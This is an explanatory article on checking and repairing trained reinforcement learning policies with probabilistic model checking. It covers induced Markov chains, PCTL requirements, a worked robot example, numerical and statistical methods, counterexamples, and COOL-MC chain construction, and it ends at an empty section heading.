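# Checking and repairing trained reinforcement learning policies with probabilistic model checking

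## Trained policies, the Markov chains they produce and probability bounds

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to do a particular thing, such as crash. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. After training, the controller and a description of its surroundings together form a system with random behaviour, so a model checker can compute the probability that the controller causes an accident. If that probability is too high, engineers change the controller and compute the probability again.

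Probabilistic model checking goes back to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to check whether randomised programs were correct. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces its spread to Bluetooth, airbags, pacemakers and satellites. Mature software such as PRISM and Storm now computes the probabilities. Safety engineers already work with similar figures, because the "safety integrity levels" behind various technical standards specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure.

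### From a policy to a Markov chain

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts in an *environment* step by step. The *state* is the situation at a given step, usually a list of numbers such as position, speed and remaining fuel. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well. Over many attempts, or *episodes*, the agent learns a *policy*, a rule for picking an action in each state.

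The standard mathematical model of an environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states with one marked as the start, the actions available in each state, a reward function, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the current state and action. If a robot's brakes wear out with use, the state has to include brake wear for this assumption to hold.

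Training searches for a policy with a high *expected return*, which is the total reward averaged over all the ways an episode could go. Later rewards are usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]. The policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s). A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy can choose among several at random. The policy is often a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one number per action.

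An MDP by itself has no single probability of an accident, because the answer depends on what the agent does. Fixing the policy settles that. Every state then has just one distribution over next states, and the result is the *induced Markov chain*, with transition probabilities

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · T(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over the actions available in s. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work through a small case. In state A the policy picks the action UP with probability 0.3, and UP leads to state B with probability 0.2. Nothing else the policy does in A leads to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. For a deterministic policy the sum has only one term.

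The chain keeps only the network's probability of each action in each state, however many layers the network has. In *COOL-MC* (2026), for example, the policy is a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons that manages a stock of blood platelets. The software runs the network on the start state to get its action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it has the whole reachable chain. Gross and Spieker's version requires discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory, meaning one that depends only on the current state.

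The quantity of interest is usually a *reachability probability*, the probability that a run of the chain ever enters a given set of states, such as the unsafe ones. A probability bound is a requirement on that number, such as "at most 0.03", and engineers write it in a logic called PCTL. Simulation can only estimate the number from sampled runs. Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that Storm computes it from the whole chain, up to a small numerical error. The result is precise only for the model, so it can be wrong for the robot if the model is inaccurate.

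### Why a high average reward does not bound the risk

Suppose a successful episode scores 100 points and a crash scores −1,000. If a policy crashes with probability p, its expected return is 100 − 1,100p. This is 99.989 at p = 0.00001 and 98.9 at p = 0.001. The second policy is 100 times as likely to crash, but its expected return is only about 1% lower. Slightly better driving in the other episodes would make up the difference.

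This can happen even when the reward and the safety requirement coincide, as they do in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The policy earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its allowed area. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that six policies with near-maximal scores each stay safe for 200 steps from every permitted starting state. They could not prove it for any of them, and one proof got only as far as step 27. A failed proof doesn't show that a policy is unsafe, because their method overestimates the set of states a policy can reach and sometimes runs out of memory. But for two of the policies they also found concrete episodes that fail. One of those two fails from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of hitting such a state.

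A near-perfect average score limits how often a policy can fail, but the limit is not very useful. The maximum score in these tests is 500, and an episode that fails before step 200 loses at least 300 points. A policy with a true average of 490 could therefore still fail this early in up to about 3% of episodes (10/300).

Random testing takes at least 1/ε episodes to give confidence that a policy's failure rate is below ε, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. In their example, a carmaker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving would have to drive about 100 million test miles to find out whether its car is worth deploying. They also measured how often a simulated humanoid fell when its task was to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it still fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes. A separate test of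 another 300,000 episodes would have a 6 to 7% chance of showing no falls.

Testing can be much more efficient than random sampling. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on data from earlier, less capable versions of the same agent and used it to choose which starting positions to test. It took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures, and even well-chosen runs give only an estimate of the failure probability.

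Sampling works well for a loose bound such as 0.03, where 99 crash-free runs in a row are enough to rule out a higher crash rate with 95% confidence. For a bound of one in a million, the same confidence takes about three million crash-free runs. Computing the probability makes the most sense when the bound is very small, or when engineers also want to know which transitions lead to crashes.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 steps. Much of the existing software for verifying neural networks misses this because it checks one decision at a time. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety because errors build up, so the policy and its environment have to be analysed together. They list rare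 events over long horizons among the field's open problems, which is a reason for caution when a model checker reports a small probability of failure.

Averaging a safety cost instead of a reward helps somewhat, but the average can rank policies differently from a direct check of their actions. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained navigation policies with several methods and counted the steps that each policy spent too close to an obstacle. They then checked, for a sample of states, whether every action the network could output under bounded sensor noise stayed within safe margins. The method with the lowest average cost, 1.17 per episode, passed in 97.4% of those states. Their own method had a higher average cost, 1.52, but passed in 99.1%. In principle an average can be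 exactly the right quantity, since an undiscounted cost of 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else has the crash probability as its expected value. However, a learning algorithm only estimates that value from a sample of episodes.

König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient for safety-critical use, and that a policy needs a proof that it never fails. That demand is reasonable for CartPole because its dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. But a robot whose wheels sometimes slip may have no policy with zero risk, and requiring such a proof would then rule out every policy, including the safest one. For systems like that, a bound on the probability of failure seems to be the only strict requirement that a policy could meet.

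### Learning, checking and repairing

In *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning*, Tacchella (2017) aims to bound the risk that an agent damages itself or its environment after learning, and proposes a general-purpose method for verifying and repairing policies, tested on an artificially generated domain. The work runs in a cycle. An ordinary learning algorithm produces a policy. Engineers combine the policy with a model of the environment to get the induced Markov chain, and a model checker computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If that probability is within the bound, they stop. Otherwise they repair the policy, trying to keep as much of its behaviour as they can, or they retrain it. Then they build the chain for the new policy and check again, because a repair can make a policy unsafe. In one of Gross's experiments, a language model wrote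 and edited the weights of the policy network. One repair raised the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but caused it to violate the safety requirement. After another round of editing, with the model checker's result as feedback, the network met the requirement again.

Constrained training, by contrast, builds a limit on cost into the learning problem. The evidence for the resulting policy is training statistics rather than the computed probability that model checking provides. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes another alternative, a "shield" that monitors the environment and blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. A checked and repaired policy runs without a shield.

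### A robot with two routes

In an invented example, a robot starts in state s0 and can either enter a narrow passage, s1, or take a detour, s2. Its policy picks the passage with probability q = 0.8 and the detour with probability 0.2. From the passage, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.90, crashes with probability 0.05 and returns to s0 with probability 0.05. On each step of the detour, it reaches the goal with probability 0.50, stays there with probability 0.49 and crashes with probability 0.01. The requirement is that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.03.

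The induced Markov chain looks like this, with the current state on the left and the next state along the top:

| From | s0 | s1 (passage) | s2 (detour) | Goal | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 (passage) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| s2 (detour) | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1. The goal and crash states lead only to themselves because the run is over. The policy affects only the first row, since the robot has no choice of action in s1 or s2. The formula above gives the entry for s0 to s1. The passage action always leads to s1 and the detour action never does, so P(s0, s1) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

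The entries in the crash column, 0.05 and 0.01, lie on either side of the permitted 0.03, but they are probabilities for a single step, not a whole run. A robot in the passage may return to s0 and have to choose again, and a robot on the detour may stay there for many steps, risking a crash at each one.

Training could lead to a preference for the passage. Suppose the goal is worth 1 point, a crash is worth nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that always takes the passage then has an expected return of 0.844 from s0, and one that always takes the detour has 0.805, because the detour tends to take longer. A penalty for crashing narrows the gap, and once it exceeds about 1.27 points, the detour has the higher return. Gross makes this point when he writes that a reward function can only trade collisions off against progress. The penalty determines which route scores better, but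 whoever sets it still has to compute the crash probability to find out whether the robot stays under 0.03.

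## Writing the safety requirement and computing its probability

A model checker takes as input the Markov chain and a formula that states the requirement exactly. The formula needs care, because a requirement that sounds right in words can become a formula that a robot satisfies without doing anything useful.

### From words to a formula

Engineers first attach labels such as "goal" and "crash" to the states of the chain. PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, then has two layers. A *path formula* is true or false of a single run, for example "the run enters a crash state at some point". The operator P turns a path formula into a statement about a state: a run from this state makes the path formula true with a probability inside a given bound. In PRISM's notation, the robot's requirement is

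`P<=0.03 [ F "crash" ]`

where F means "eventually". With a question mark in place of the bound, as in `P=? [ F "crash" ]`, the tool returns the probability itself. That is usually more useful than a yes or no, since, as Gross notes, one number settles every bound on the same path formula.

The PRISM manual's page *The P operator* defines the other path operators. The formula `a U b` ("until") is true of a run if b holds at some step and a holds at every step before it. The formula `a U<=5 b` ("bounded until") also requires b to hold within five steps. PRISM has a separate operator, R, for averages such as the average time or energy that a run takes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues present R as an extension of the logic.

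The table shows one formula of each kind applied to the robot with two routes and to a second robot that stays in s0 forever. The label "end" marks both the goal state and the crash state.

| Requirement in words | Formula | Robot with two routes | Robot that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with probability at most 0.03 | `P<=0.03 [ F "crash" ]` | 0.0458, fails | 0, passes |
| Reaches the goal without crashing first, with probability at least 0.97 | `P>=0.97 [ !"crash" U "goal" ]` | 0.9542, fails | 0, fails |
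| Does so within 5 steps, with probability at least 0.9 | `P>=0.9 [ !"crash" U<=5 "goal" ]` | 0.9395, passes | 0, fails |
| Takes at most 3 steps on average until the run ends | `R<=3 [ F "end" ]` | 2.28, passes | infinite, fails |

The motionless robot satisfies the first formula, so repairing a policy against that formula alone could produce a robot that does nothing and still passes the check. The until formula rules this out because it requires the robot to reach the goal. For the robot with two routes, the first two rows are equivalent, since each of its runs eventually ends at the goal or in a crash, and 0.0458 and 0.9542 add up to 1. The two formulas differ only when a run can go on forever. PRISM also has a "weak until", written W, which doesn't require the robot to reach the goal, so replacing U with W in the second row would let the motionless robot pass again.

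In the last row, `R<=3 [ F "goal" ]`, which limits the expected number of steps to the goal, would be false for this robot because it sometimes crashes. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines this expectation as infinite whenever the chance of reaching the target is below 1. With "end" as the target, the expectation is finite, but a quick crash counts as a short run. A time limit therefore needs a separate safety formula as well.

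### Unsafe states, horizon and threshold

The engineer has to decide which states count as unsafe. If only the crash state counts, the policy enters an unsafe state with probability 0.0458. If the engineer also counts the narrow passage as a precaution, the probability is 0.804 for the same policy and chain.

The probability of `F "crash"` is the same whether or not a crash ends the run, because a run satisfies the formula once it has crashed. For other formulas, the choice can change the result greatly. Suppose a technician puts the robot back in s0 after every crash. The robot then reaches the goal with probability 1, so `P>=0.97 [ F "goal" ]` holds, even though the robot still crashes at least once in 4.6% of runs. The until formula still gives 0.9542. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a small grid robot that can drive through a "hazard" state and carry on, and one of their sample requirements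 limits the expected number of hazard visits in the first k steps to 4.5. An expected count suits scrapes and wear, but a probability makes more sense for damage that ends the mission.

The horizon is the number of steps that the formula covers. The robot needs at least two steps to crash, so its crash probability is 0 within one step and 0.042 within two. Each step is one transition of the model, so the horizon's length in seconds depends on how much real time a transition represents. The requirement can omit the horizon if the robot's runs end. If the robot starts a new trip whenever it reaches the goal, any fixed nonzero risk per trip makes the probability of eventually crashing 1, and `P<=0.03 [ F "crash" ]` fails for every policy that keeps making trips. The requirement must then cover one trip or a fixed number of trips. Over ten trips, this robot's crash probability is 37%. To keep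 it below 0.03, the risk per trip would have to be about 0.003 or less.

Running the query `Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]` on the MDP, before fixing a policy, shows whether any policy can meet the threshold, because it returns the lowest crash probability that any policy achieves. Here the minimum is 0.0196, for a robot that always takes the detour, so a threshold of 0.03 is attainable and 0.01 is not. If the robot were also allowed to wait in s0, the minimum would drop to 0, but only because the robot could avoid crashing by waiting there forever, which is useless.

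The result also depends on the starting state. PRISM evaluates a formula from the model's initial state, and if the model has several initial states, the bound must hold from all of them.

### The equations for the robot

Let x(s) be the probability that a run from state s ever reaches an unsafe state. For an unsafe state, x(s) = 1. For a state from which no path leads to an unsafe state, x(s) = 0. For every other state,

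x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The risk in a state is the average of the risks in the states that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities.

The case x(s) = 0 is needed because the equations can have many solutions without it. For the motionless robot, the general equation reduces to x(s0) = x(s0), which any number satisfies. Model checkers therefore search the graph for states that cannot reach an unsafe state and set their values to 0 before doing any arithmetic.

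Write p0, p1 and p2 for the crash probabilities from s0, s1 (the passage) and s2 (the detour). The goal contributes 0 and the crash state contributes 1, so the table of transitions gives

p0 = 0.8·p1 + 0.2·p2

p1 = 0.05 + 0.05·p0

p2 = 0.01 + 0.49·p2

The last equation contains only p2. Moving 0.49·p2 to the left gives 0.51·p2 = 0.01, so p2 = 0.01/0.51 = 0.0196. That is nearly twice the 0.01 risk of a single step. Substituting p1 and p2 into the first equation gives

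p0 = 0.8·(0.05 + 0.05·p0) + 0.2·0.0196 = 0.0439 + 0.04·p0

so 0.96·p0 = 0.0439 and p0 = 0.0458. The limit is 0.03, so the policy fails. From the passage, the risk is p1 = 0.0523.

### Iteration, exact arithmetic and rounding

Solving by substitution is the same idea as Gaussian elimination, which becomes slow for chains with very many states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that tools usually iterate instead. The simplest version starts with 1 for the unsafe states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new ones. For the robot, p0 becomes 0.042 after two rounds, 0.0451 after four and 0.0456 after six. After k rounds, the value is exactly the probability of crashing within k steps, so the procedure also handles bounded formulas.

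For about a decade, tools stopped when a round changed the values by less than some small ε. Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that this rule doesn't keep the error below ε, as Hartmanns recounts in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021). For example, suppose a state leads to itself with probability 0.999999 and otherwise to a crash or the goal with equal probability. The true crash probability is 0.5. The first round changes the value from 0 to 0.0000005, so a tool that stops when the absolute change is below 0.000001 would report 0.0000005.

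*Interval iteration* fixes the stopping rule by running a second sequence that starts too high. For the robot, the upper sequence starts at 1 and reaches 0.0524 after six rounds, so the true value lies between 0.0456 and 0.0524. The tool stops when the gap between the sequences is small enough. Sometimes it could stop much earlier, as with this robot, whose lower value exceeds 0.03 after two rounds. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) found in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that methods with this kind of guarantee take only a little longer.

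Rounding is a separate source of error, because computers normally store numbers with a fixed number of binary digits and can't represent even 1/10 exactly that way. Hartmanns took a small chain whose true probability is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸ and checked whether it is at most 1/2. PRISM with its default settings wrongly returned "yes", and so did Storm, even when he requested a method with guaranteed error bounds. Both returned the correct result in exact mode, which works with fractions and would give 7/153 for the robot. Exact arithmetic is practical only for fairly small models, so Hartmanns instead controlled the direction of rounding, which keeps the lower and upper values on the correct sides of the true probability. He also noted that a tool should return "unknown" when the threshold falls between these two values, and that none of the tools he looked at appeared to do this.

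For a robot, the stopping rule matters more than rounding, because a stopping error can make a probability of 0.5 come out as nearly 0. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁸ is far smaller than the uncertainty in the model's probabilities. For example, if the crash probability in the passage were 0.06 instead of 0.05, with a correspondingly lower chance of reaching the goal, p0 would rise from 0.0458 to 0.0541.

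### PRISM, Storm and MRMC

All three model checkers compute the probability numerically. MRMC is the most basic and works on an explicit list of states and transitions. PRISM has its own modelling language and can store very large models as decision diagrams, which save memory by sharing repeated structure. It can also estimate probabilities by simulation. Storm reads several languages, including PRISM's, and can work with explicit lists, decision diagrams or a mixture. Its Python interface makes it easy to build into other software. COOL-MC uses Storm to check trained policies. Hensel and colleagues report that in a 2019 competition Storm solved more benchmark problems than the other general-purpose tools and was generally faster.

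Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2016), in *Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies*, compared PRISM, MRMC and COMICS on policies that robots had learned. Their case studies included real and simulated robots that navigated, handled objects or reached for targets, and the tools did the computation in an automated method for verifying and repairing the policies. COMICS suited repair because it was built to show where a violation comes from, which the numerical methods in PRISM and MRMC did not do at the time. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It did not include Storm, which became publicly available only in 2017.

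### Sampling runs

When a chain has too many states to store, *statistical model checking* estimates the probability from simulated runs. The tool simulates N runs, counts how many satisfy the path formula, and attaches a margin of error ε and a confidence level 1 − δ to the result. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* gives a formula for the number of runs:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.689. An error of at most 0.05 takes 738 runs, but that margin is too wide to be useful for a threshold of 0.03. An error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445 runs. That would probably settle the robot's case, since an estimate near 0.046 with a margin of 0.01 stays clear of 0.03. An error of at most 0.001 takes about 1.84 million runs. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs, and going from 95% to 99.9% at an error of 0.01 only increases the number to 38,005.

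The formula requires more runs than necessary because it holds for any true probability. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, an older method designed for yes-or-no outcomes. It requires at most 9,701 runs, with the worst case at a probability of one half, compared with 18,445 for the formula.

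Many tools instead cut the number of runs by using textbook confidence intervals, which contain the true value less often than they should. Budde and colleagues surveyed the tools' default methods and found that only 2 of 10 tools used one with a proven guarantee when the user specifies the error and the tool chooses the number of runs. They also tested some of the weaker methods on 44 benchmark problems about expected rewards. One common stopping rule should have produced intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time, but on its worst problem only 72% of them did. PRISM's default method has no proven guarantee, so a user who needs one has to select the method that uses the formula above.

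If the user only needs to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold, a sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The user sets a small zone around the threshold in which either answer is acceptable. Some allowance like this is hard to avoid because, as Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, more samples never make the test more accurate if the true probability equals the threshold exactly.

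A formula without a horizon may never become true or false on a given run, for example if the robot stands still. PRISM therefore cuts simulated runs off at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if any are still undecided. If someone simulates the MDP without building in the trained policy, PRISM picks actions uniformly at random and displays a warning. For the robot with two routes, the estimate would then be about 0.036, the risk when the robot is equally likely to take either route from s0.

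### Finding the states behind a failure

The number 0.0458 shows that the policy fails, but not where. In ordinary model checking, a single bad run refutes "the system never crashes", but a single crash doesn't refute "the system crashes with probability at most 0.03". Jansen, Ábrahám and colleagues (2012), in *The COMICS Tool*, therefore define a *counterexample* as a set of finite paths that all end in an unsafe state and whose combined probability exceeds the bound.

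To build a small counterexample, a tool collects the most probable paths to a crash first. It can assign each transition with probability P a length of −ln P. Probabilities multiply along a path while lengths add up, so the most probable path to a crash is the shortest one, and standard shortest-path algorithms can find it. For the robot, the path s0 → s1 → crash has length 0.223 + 2.996 = 3.219 and probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. This exceeds 0.03, so the path is a complete counterexample by itself. The most direct crash on the detour, s0 → s2 → crash, has a probability of only 0.002.

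The closer the limit is to the true probability, the more paths the counterexample needs. With a limit of 0.043, the tool would also need that detour path and the path on which the robot enters the passage, returns to s0 and crashes on its second attempt (probability 0.0016). *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) defines the smallest counterexample as the one with the fewest paths and, among those, the highest combined probability. Loops can make even this counterexample huge, because every extra trip round a loop is another path. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) groups paths that behave alike outside the loops, since someone looking for the fault learns much the same from each.

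COMICS can instead return a *critical subsystem*, a part of the chain in which the probability of reaching an unsafe state is still above the bound. If the robot's chain keeps only s0, the passage and the crash state, the crash probability is 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417, which is already above the limit. With the detour in place of the passage, it is 0.0039. Jansen and colleagues tried COMICS on a model of an anonymity protocol with 3,515 states and a total probability of 0.2346. For a bound of 0.15, it found a critical subsystem of 182 states in 0.14 seconds. For a bound of 0.23, the subsystem grew to 900 states, so a policy that only just fails can be harder to diagnose than one that fails badly. On a version with over a million states, the search method that found these small subsystems timed out after two hours, while a faster one found a subsystem of 5,250 states in 19 seconds.

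The later tool *SWITSS* (2020) also computes small subsystems of this kind. Storm instead works on the model's source code and returns the smallest portion that already violates the requirement. Engineers may find that easier to read than a list of numbered states.

A counterexample shows which states and transitions contribute to the risk, but the policy may not control all of those transitions. The robot's counterexample has two transitions. The environment fixes the 0.05 probability of moving from the passage to a crash, so a repair driven by this counterexample would have to reduce the 0.8 probability that the policy moves the robot from s0 to the passage.

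## Building the Markov chain from a written model of the environment

The robot with two routes has five states, so its transitions fit in a small table. For anything much larger, engineers describe the environment in a modelling language, and software works out the states and transitions from the description. The robot's environment takes a few lines in the PRISM language:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..4] init 0;  // 0 start, 1 passage, 2 detour, 3 goal, 4 crash
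  [passage] s=0 -> 1:(s'=1);
  [detour]  s=0 -> 1:(s'=2);
  [go]      s=1 -> 0.90:(s'=3) + 0.05:(s'=4) + 0.05:(s'=0);
  [go]      s=2 -> 0.50:(s'=3) + 0.49:(s'=2) + 0.01:(s'=4);
  [stop]    s>2 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "goal" = s=3;
label "crash" = s=4;
```

Each line that begins with square brackets is a *command*. It names an action, gives the condition under which the action is available, and lists the possible next states with their probabilities. This model has a single variable, s. A model with several variables has a state for every combination of their values, so a page of commands can define millions of states.

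The code does not specify whether the agent takes the passage or the detour. COOL-MC, an open-source tool that connects reinforcement learning to Storm, combines a model like this with a trained policy to build the induced Markov chain.

### Following the policy from state to state

The platelet study, *COOL-MC*, gives the procedure as pseudocode. In words, it is:

1. Begin with an empty chain and go to the model's initial state.
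2. If the state is already in the chain, or if nothing that happens after it can change whether the formula holds, do not explore it.
3. Otherwise add the state and its labels to the chain, and run the policy on it to get an action.
4. Find that action's command in the model, and add a transition to each next state that has a probability above 0.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of those next states. When no unexplored states remain, pass the chain to Storm.

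Suppose the robot's policy always picks `detour` in state 0. That action leads only to state 2, where the only action, `go`, leads to the goal, to a crash or back to state 2. The procedure then stops, because state 2 is already in the chain, a crash satisfies the formula `F "crash"`, and the goal leads only to itself. The resulting chain has four states and leaves out the passage, and Storm returns a crash probability of 0.0196.

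The policy can be a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) described each state in a prompt and fixed the random seeds so that the same state always produced the same action. The policy's input can also differ from the environment model's variables. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a model that identifies each state only by a number, and converted that number into the 47 clinical measurements that the policy takes as input.

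### How large the chain becomes

The 2022 paper that introduced the tool, *COOL-MC*, gives sizes and times for several trained policies, all measured on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the taxi task, a taxi must finish two jobs without running out of fuel. Crazy Climber and James Bond are simplified Atari games. In the collision task, an agent shares a square grid with two moving obstacles.

| Environment | States in MDP | States in chain | Transitions in MDP | Transitions in chain | Building (s) | Checking (s) |
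|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 4.8 | about 0 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 | 0.3 | about 0 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 499,712 | 32,772 | 175 | about 0 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision, 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
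| Collision, 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

The taxi's chain has only 3% of the MDP's states, because a taxi that always takes the same action in the same state never reaches most combinations of position, fuel level and passenger. The reduction is larger for the platelet policy, whose chain has 5,209 of the MDP's 1,684,220 states.

In the collision task, an agent and two obstacles can be arranged on a 10×10 grid in 100³ = 1,000,000 ways. The chain contains a state for every arrangement, because the obstacles move whatever the agent does and any arrangement can come up under the policy. But the chain has only about a quarter of the full model's transitions, because it keeps one of the agent's four actions in each state. This reduction allowed Storm to check the chain, whereas it ran out of memory on the full 10×10 model. On the 12×12 grid, COOL-MC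 still built the chain, but the check failed.

A poor policy can also produce a small chain. An example in COOL-MC's documentation, *MC PIA*, uses the same 10×10 grid with a policy trained for just two episodes. Its chain has 100,000 states, the number to expect if the agent only moves along one row or column (10 × 100 × 100). The agent collides after 291 steps on average, compared with 471 for the policy in the table.

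Building the chain takes far longer than checking it, with the most striking gap for James Bond, where building took 33 minutes and checking took 0.28 seconds. COOL-MC runs the network once for every state it adds, so the method saves memory but takes more time. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) covers *deep statistical model checking*, which handles chains too large to store by applying the sampling described earlier to a trained policy running inside the written model.

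### Deterministic and stochastic policies

The original COOL-MC treated a stochastic policy as if it always took its most probable action. Gross and Spieker instead include every action with a probability above 0 and weight its transitions by that probability. They compared this with the original method and with checking the whole MDP without a policy. Each cell below gives the number of states, the computed probability and the total time.

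| Question | Most probable action only | Full stochastic policy | Whole MDP, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does a chicken get across the road? | 123; 0.7; 2.5 s | 496; 0.7; 11 s | 496; 1.0; 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber: does the climber ever collide with an object? | 8,192; 0.0; 146 s | 40,960; 1.0; 1,313 s | 40,960; 1.0; 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: does the agent collide in under 100 steps? | 625; 0.84; 1.5 s | 15,625; 0.84; 1,325 s | 15,625; 1.0; 2.0 s |

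On Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0 and the full policy gives 1. The most probable actions never lead to a collision, but the policy occasionally picks others. Because the formula sets no time limit, even a small recurring risk eventually makes a collision certain. The figure of 0 is right if the deployed controller always takes the most probable action, as engineers often arrange after training, but a controller that still samples its actions from the policy has a collision probability of 1.

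The full stochastic policy reached every state of the MDP in all three environments. This is likely to be common, because networks usually compute their action probabilities with the softmax function, which in principle never gives an action a probability of exactly 0. The chain still has fewer transitions than the MDP, because transitions from different actions to the same next state merge into one. In Avoidance, the chain had 892,165 transitions and the MDP had 1,529,185.

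Checking the whole MDP took at most two seconds because no network has to run. But the result is a bound over all policies, so a collision probability of 1.0 only means that some policy is sure to collide. The bound shows that the trained policy meets the requirement only when the bound itself is low enough. For the robot with two routes, the highest crash probability for any policy is 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526, which comes from always taking the passage. If the requirement were 0.06 instead of 0.03, every policy would meet it, and there would be no need to run the network.

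### When the network picks an unavailable action

A network normally has one output per action, so it can give the highest value to an action that the model doesn't allow in the current state. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross explains. This lets the construction continue, but the computed probability applies to the network combined with the substitution rule.

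The rule can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose the robot's network picks `go` in state 0, where only `detour` and `passage` are available. COOL-MC substitutes `detour`, which comes first alphabetically, and the robot passes with a crash probability of 0.0196. If the modeller had named the longer route `side_road`, the substitute would be `passage`, and the same network would fail with a crash probability of 0.0526. The real robot therefore has to use the same rule as the checker, and it would be better to choose the fallback action for safety than by alphabetical order.

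COOL-MC's documentation recommends making every action available in every state where possible, and the tool can penalise unavailable choices during training. A study of bridge maintenance, also titled *COOL-MC*, assumes that all actions are always available. When a language model's reply contains no valid action, Gross and colleagues use either a default action or an error message. For a safety check, the error seems preferable, because it forces someone to decide what the controller should do.

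### Policies with memory and agents that take turns

This procedure can't directly handle a policy with memory, because COOL-MC runs the policy only once per state. Suppose the robot tries the passage once and, if it comes back to the start, takes the detour from then on. Its action in state 0 then depends on what happened earlier. Adding the memory to the state solves this by splitting state 0 into "start, passage untried" and "start, passage tried". The crash probability is then 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.0196 = 0.051.

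One bit of memory is easy to add to the chain, but a *recurrent* neural network stores its memory as a list of real numbers, which can take far too many values to become states. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a workaround for agents that see only part of their environment. Engineers train the recurrent network, extract a controller with a limited number of memory states, check that controller, and use the result to improve the policy. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) found this approach competitive with the best tools that compute such controllers directly. The guarantee covers only the extracted controller, so the robot should run that instead of the original network. No method can succeed in every case, because finding a policy that meets a given requirement under partial observation is undecidable in general.

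The same procedure works for several agents if they take turns. The state then needs a variable for whose turn it is, and the tool runs that agent's policy to get the action. Since every agent's policy is fixed, no choices remain and the result is again a Markov chain. This chain describes all the agents together, so retraining one of them means building a new chain. If the agents move at the same time, the model can use joint actions, but the number of these grows quickly with the number of agents. In the bridge study, even a single agent that picks one of four measures for each of three bridges has 4³ = 64 combinations to choose from.

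When another agent's policy is unknown, for example when a robot shares a corridor with someone else's robot, the model can leave that agent's choices open. The result is an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Storm can compute the highest crash probability over everything the other robot might do.

### Permissive policies

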